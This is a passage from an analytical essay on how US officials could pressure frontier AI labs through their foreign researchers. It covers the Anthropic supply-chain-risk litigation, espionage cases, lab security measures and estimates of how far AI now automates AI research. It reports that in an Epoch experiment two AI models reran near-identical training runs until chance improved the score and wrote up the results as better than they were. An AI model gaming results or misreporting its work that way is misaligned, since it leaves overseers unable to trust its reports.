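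Michael acknowledged that other large American labs also employ foreigners, but he considered the risk smaller there because those labs had given technical and security assurances and their leaders had behaved responsibly. By this reasoning, a Chinese engineer who left Anthropic for one of those labs would pose less risk, even if her conduct and Beijing's power over her parents stayed the same.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in his own declaration that Anthropic staff had been vetted for government security clearances. As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared employees had built the models it supplied for classified work. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't cover Chinese citizens, who ordinarily cannot hold clearances. Chinese researchers may still have helped develop the general methods and models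 behind the classified versions.

The timing also weakens Michael's argument. He had made the case for the label two weeks earlier, in a four-page memorandum. The reasons quoted from it in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are hidden backdoors, the company's terms of service and its increasingly hostile dealings with the press, and none of them concerns foreign staff.

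The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Such a clearance depends mainly on a company's ownership, leadership and security arrangements, so officials didn't necessarily investigate every researcher. Still, according to the court, the Pentagon had identified no potential supply-chain risk before 2 March.

On 27 August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then the government relied on only "trust" to set Anthropic apart from other AI companies. The government's lawyer had taken a similar line in a second case in Washington in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. A large Chinese workforce could hardly distinguish Anthropic from competitors that recruit from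 the same universities.

Anthropic lost the Washington case, which concerned a different procurement statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges could settle whether the label is lawful without deciding whether Chinese employees are a security risk.

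### Espionage cases at AI companies

The clearest proven case involving China is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer. From 2022 to 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. He pasted material into a notes application on his laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

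A theft counts as economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. Ding had applied to a government-supported talent programme in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China build better computing infrastructure. The case shows that a single employee can take valuable AI secrets to benefit China. It is poor evidence for the Pentagon's particular fear, because Ding seems to have acted out of ambition and there was no sign that anyone had threatened him or his family.

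In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room at the company's headquarters. Officials said he wanted to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology (Associated Press, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The engineer is a Saudi national who joined the company in 2025 (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). OpenAI fired him, and he faces federal charges (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). It is unclear from the officials' account whether he intended the recordings for a government, a competitor or himself.

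Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, mentions another case, that of a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, the data-analysis company. Excluding Chinese citizens would not have stopped either suspect. Checking nationality also would not have caught David Greenglass or Theodore Hall, the Americans who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

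### Former intelligence officers at the labs

Labs have responded by building security departments that resemble a government's. Constantin, citing a Financial Times report of November 2026, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

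Anthropic has hired people from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In its stock-market filing, the company warned that people apply for jobs under false identities, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

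These measures can limit the damage from any state's hold over an employee. If no single researcher can copy a model's weights, a foreign agency gains less by threatening her parents. Locked rooms and access logs also apply to everyone, so they protect against thieves of any nationality. None of this protects the parents, though, and a lab can't stop Chinese police from pressuring them.

### When one state's power becomes another's suspicion

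Michael argued from what Beijing might make Chinese employees do, and did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. Employees therefore cannot disprove his argument by behaving well. When China claims more power over its citizens, it strengthens the American argument for excluding them, even if it never uses that power.

Chinese officials reason in much the same way when they restrict travel. They can worry that Americans will recruit an Alibaba researcher or question him at a conference without suspecting him of disloyalty. Someone with a Stanford doctorate and former colleagues at OpenAI is presumably a bigger worry than someone who has never left China, so the foreign experience that makes a researcher valuable also gives the government a reason to keep him at home.

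Shutting Chinese researchers out of important work in the United States could help Beijing, because they might go home even if nobody threatened them. Individual checks like those proposed in Just Security would make that less likely, but having parents in China would still count against a researcher.

The conflict is sharpest when a foreign government puts pressure on someone. Suppose a police officer visits a researcher's parents and asks what their daughter does at Anthropic. Anthropic needs to know, and former intelligence officers on its staff may be well qualified to help her. But telling them gives them evidence that a foreign state can pressure her, and she may lose access to her work. If they pass the report to the US government, it could also count against her when she applies to renew her visa. Anthropic could promise not to punish her for reporting the visit, but it could not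 make that promise for the State Department.

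## Whether a hold over staff is a hold over the lab

A government that can deport researchers or shut them out of their work gains power over their lab only if the lab would give something up to keep them. The lab may instead replace them, or move them to another country and carry on. Whether it would make concessions depends on how much its research still needs them, and AI systems now do a growing part of that work.

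### Two forecasts of vetted labs

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought security would eventually have to include clearances, extreme vetting, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He worried mainly that secrets would leak, and said little about how many researchers could get a clearance or what the project would lose without the others.

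*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what such a project would need, says that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. It discusses them as a potential insider threat because the Chinese Communist Party is known to exploit people's family and financial ties.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading lab is a fictional company called OpenBrain. From May 2027, its contract with the Pentagon requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time, but some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their roles or their jobs, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Losing them is "only somewhat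 costly" because AI already does so much of OpenBrain's research. The requirement also fails to remove a spy, who is not a Chinese national and keeps passing secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps employees that summer.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were optimistic about clearances. Ordinarily only citizens can hold one, so a real lab would probably lose more people than OpenBrain unless the president changed the rules. Clearing staff in two months would also be very fast. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that even the government's expedited procedures for hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months, and that clearances are a further obstacle.

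These forecasts have only partly come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared his predictions with the record up to May 2026. Most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of his political proposals had made no progress. The labs had not merged, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to build the project he proposed.

Lab staff still face no general clearance requirement. In August 2025, 60 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance* (2025) gave a 40 percent chance that the government would impose one before 2028 on the people leading research at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The June 2026 order and the NSA's reported proposal on cryptography have since made that look more likely. Clearances are also spreading through ordinary contracts. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security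 Specialist* describes a team that obtains them for employees on the company's classified programmes.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenBrain could spare its foreign staff because AI did so much of the work there. The best evidence on how close a real lab has come to that point is from METR, which tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data on unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

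The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

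Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. That analysis might have shown how far the company still depends on particular kinds of staff.

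Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and that extra computing power accounts for much of it. Researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more.

Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress would mean that individual researchers have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates their speed-up from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if abilities improve twice as fast and only the methods have sped up, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods take both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, progress varies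 as the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

Other evidence supports this. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty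 and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models and found that the models' research abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

### AI without the researchers

None of this shows how a lab would do without its researchers. METR measured people working with AI, and the research group Epoch AI has tested AI working alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips. They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

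After Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training, the method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so people had to check everything. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea can be as hard for them as coming up with one.

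*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported a similar result from a July 2026 study. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

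These tests probably understate what AI can do inside a lab, which has stronger unreleased models and far more computing power, and they go out of date quickly. But they are consistent with METR's finding, because a tool can make a skilled person ten times faster and still do poor work without one.

Labs still need people mainly to choose what to try, plan it, and judge whether the result is real. An Anthropic study of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, found that they made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Most of those users do not train frontier models, so the split inside a lab may differ.

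### An illustration: losing 400 of 1,000 researchers

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 1,000 researchers and a new rule shuts out 400 of them. If the lab keeps all its computers and its research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power s, output falls to 0.6^s of its previous level.

| Assumption | Output that remains | Fall | Progress lost over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
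| s = 0.5 | 0.6^0.5, or 77% | about 23% | nearly three months |
| s = 0.1 | 0.6^0.1, or 95% | about 5% | about 18 days |
| A person must approve every project | 600 out of 1,000, or 60% | 40% | nearly five months |

An s of 0.5 means people and computers matter about equally, as in Cotra's calculation. Output falls by less than 40 percent because the remaining 600 researchers still have all the computers, so each can run more experiments. In Tadepalli's model s is 0.55, and the loss would be 24 percent. A year at this reduced pace could set a lab back about 90 days, which by some estimates is American labs' entire lead over Chinese models.

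With an s of 0.1, doubling the research staff would raise output by only 7 percent, presumably because AI does nearly everything and a few more supervisors add little. Nobody has measured a value this low at a real lab. However small s is, the formula also gives zero output with no staff, whereas a fully automated lab would keep working.

If every project needs a person's approval and the approvers are already at full capacity, 600 people can approve only 60 percent as many projects as 1,000 could. Better AI doesn't help, because projects still have to wait for the same people. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, describes a similar limit on the benefits of faster coding. If a researcher spent half her time on other work that nothing could replace, even instant coding could at most double her output.

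The lab could avoid much of this loss by dropping the approval rule, but it would then rely on unchecked results from systems that may exaggerate them. Shutting out 400 researchers might therefore leave a lab almost as fast as before but much less careful, and neither the government nor the public could tell this from its benchmark scores.

### Whether AI multiplies people or replaces them

The effect of losing staff on the lab's output depends on how AI produces Cotra's tenfold speed-up. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, shutting out 400 of 1,000 researchers still removes 40 percent of the lab's labour, and with an s of 0.5 output falls by 23 percent. If the AI is instead a separate workforce, equal to 9,000 more researchers, that needs no direction, the same 400 people are only 4 percent of the labour, and output falls by 2 percent.

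OpenBrain in *AI 2027* is closer to the second case. Cotra describes something like the first when she compares the speed-up to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. AI then makes each person more valuable. If officials locked an engineer out for a month, the lab would lose ten months of work at the old speed. Epoch AI's tests suggest that labs were still closer to the first case in late 2026, since the agents did so badly without people to direct them.

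Real labs combine the two. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. A lab could lose many of the people who write routine code with little effect, but losing the same number of people who decide which experiments get scarce computing power might stop whole projects.

### People who are hard to replace

The calculations so far treat researchers as interchangeable, but some matter far more than others. In the *AI 2027* scenario, most of OpenBrain's human staff contribute nothing useful by June 2027, yet losing all the human staff would still halve the pace of research. Nearly all of that slowdown must come from losing the few people whose judgement the AI cannot match. A government might therefore halve the company's pace by removing the right 20 people, while removing 400 of the others would not slow it.

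Some people are hard to replace because few others have the same access. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, facilities for highly classified work divide information among separate areas, and few people have access to more than one. This limits what a spy can steal, but it also makes the organisation dependent on the few who can see how the parts fit together. If a large training run fails and one of the two engineers who understand the whole system has lost access, the data centre sits idle, and the size of that loss has little to do with her share of the staff.

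A lab can usually replace such people before long. Colleagues can learn the system, and AI that has read all of the lab's code and records can help them. But officials may only need to delay the lab when it is about to release a model or close a round of investment.

Officials would also need to know whom to choose. A clearance requirement or a nationality rule affects a whole category of people, including many the lab can spare. Revoking a visa affects one person, but an outsider reading a staff list could easily pick the wrong one, since a famous author of old papers may now matter less than an unknown engineer. Detailed vetting would solve this problem for the government. The graduated scheme in Just Security makes sense as a security measure, but if officials did the vetting, they would have a list of the employees the company most needs.

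### What a lab can do

Moving a researcher abroad works best against deportation. OpenAI did something like this when it kept Kai Chen on staff in Canada. Relocation would not have helped against the June 2026 order, which also covered staff abroad, and would not help against a clearance rule. The researcher would also depend on a new government for her visa. If several labs built up large research offices in London, British officials would have some of the leverage American officials have now.

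Paying for lawyers helps when a judge can overrule the decision, as one did for Kseniia Petrova, but it helps much less against a visa revocation by the State Department or an individual clearance decision. Even a successful case can take too long. Petrova was away from her laboratory for almost a year, and an AI research project can become obsolete in that time.

The lab and the researcher may also want different things from the case. She wants to stay, while her employer may be negotiating with the same administration over a contract or the release of its next model. A quiet transfer to another office could suit the company better than a ruling against the government. She'd be safer with her own lawyer, whom the lab pays but does not instruct.

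A lab could also put American citizens in the posts it most needs to keep filled. Neither an export order nor a citizenship requirement would then remove them. This takes time if the best person for a post is foreign, and a naturalised citizen with parents in China might still fail to get a clearance. The approach also offers no protection against a president who suspends citizens' clearances, as Trump did at SentinelOne.

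Promoting staff by nationality also creates legal problems. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that the main federal law on job discrimination does not forbid employers to prefer citizens unless the purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Employers have a defence where national security rules require citizenship for a post, but a lab could not easily rely on a rule that does not exist yet. Foreign researchers would also notice that the best posts were closed to them. The surveys after the China Initiative suggest that people who feel under suspicion start to think about leaving, so the lab could cause the loss it was trying to prevent.

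Protest is more likely to work when the whole industry feels threatened. The administration reportedly dropped its idea of barring foreign employees from frontier models because companies objected. Staff can also press their own employers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But a government does not need to keep its critics' goodwill the way an employer does. The people with the most at stake would also find it hardest to join in, because a consular officer can see whether an engineer on an H-1B has signed a public letter.

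Solidarity is weaker still if officials act against only one lab, because its competitors could hire the people it lost. This might be a good outcome for a researcher, since another company can petition for her visa and she keeps her career. But it would hurt her old employer more, because a rival would gain the expert it lost. In the Pentagon's declaration about Anthropic, Emil Michael had already argued that foreign staff posed less risk at other labs. A government that acted on this reasoning would have a strong hold over the company but little over the researchers, who could escape by resigning.

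A lab might also give officials what they want, even if it could have absorbed the loss, because its managers care about their colleagues or fear that the next measure will be worse. The calculation of lost output would then understate the government's power.

### Fewer people, each easier to reach

If automation makes most researchers unnecessary, a government might find it easier to pressure the rest. Suppose AI does almost all the work at a lab, and 30 people set the AI's goals and check its results. Officials who wanted to influence the company would have only 30 people to study, and would soon know whose green card was pending or whose brother lived in Shenzhen. They could also act with little publicity, since newspapers might not report three cancelled visas.

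The remaining staff would also know more. A government that wants to keep something secret has to worry about hundreds of possible witnesses in a lab of 1,000 researchers, but in a lab of 30 it might have to frighten only a few. This power over speech does not depend on s. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its safety sympathisers because they might talk. Its research barely suffers, but outsiders lose the people most likely to warn them. A government could therefore silence an automated lab easily even if threatening its staff would do little to its output.

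However, a company that needs only 30 people can choose them carefully. It could hire citizens with no relatives abroad, pay them enough that they could resign and live on the money for years, and keep them out of classified work. Immigration officials would have no power over such a team. The company would have to give up most of the world's best researchers, but it might accept that if AI could do most of their work.

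A government could also put pressure on an automated lab through its data centres and models instead of its staff. Models need huge data centres, which cannot move to another country at short notice, and Lutnick showed in June 2026 that an order about the models themselves could take them offline within hours. Tadepalli thinks his estimate favours rules on the computing power used for research. If he is right about what drives progress, officials who control a lab's supply of chips would have a stronger hold over it than those who control its staff's visas.
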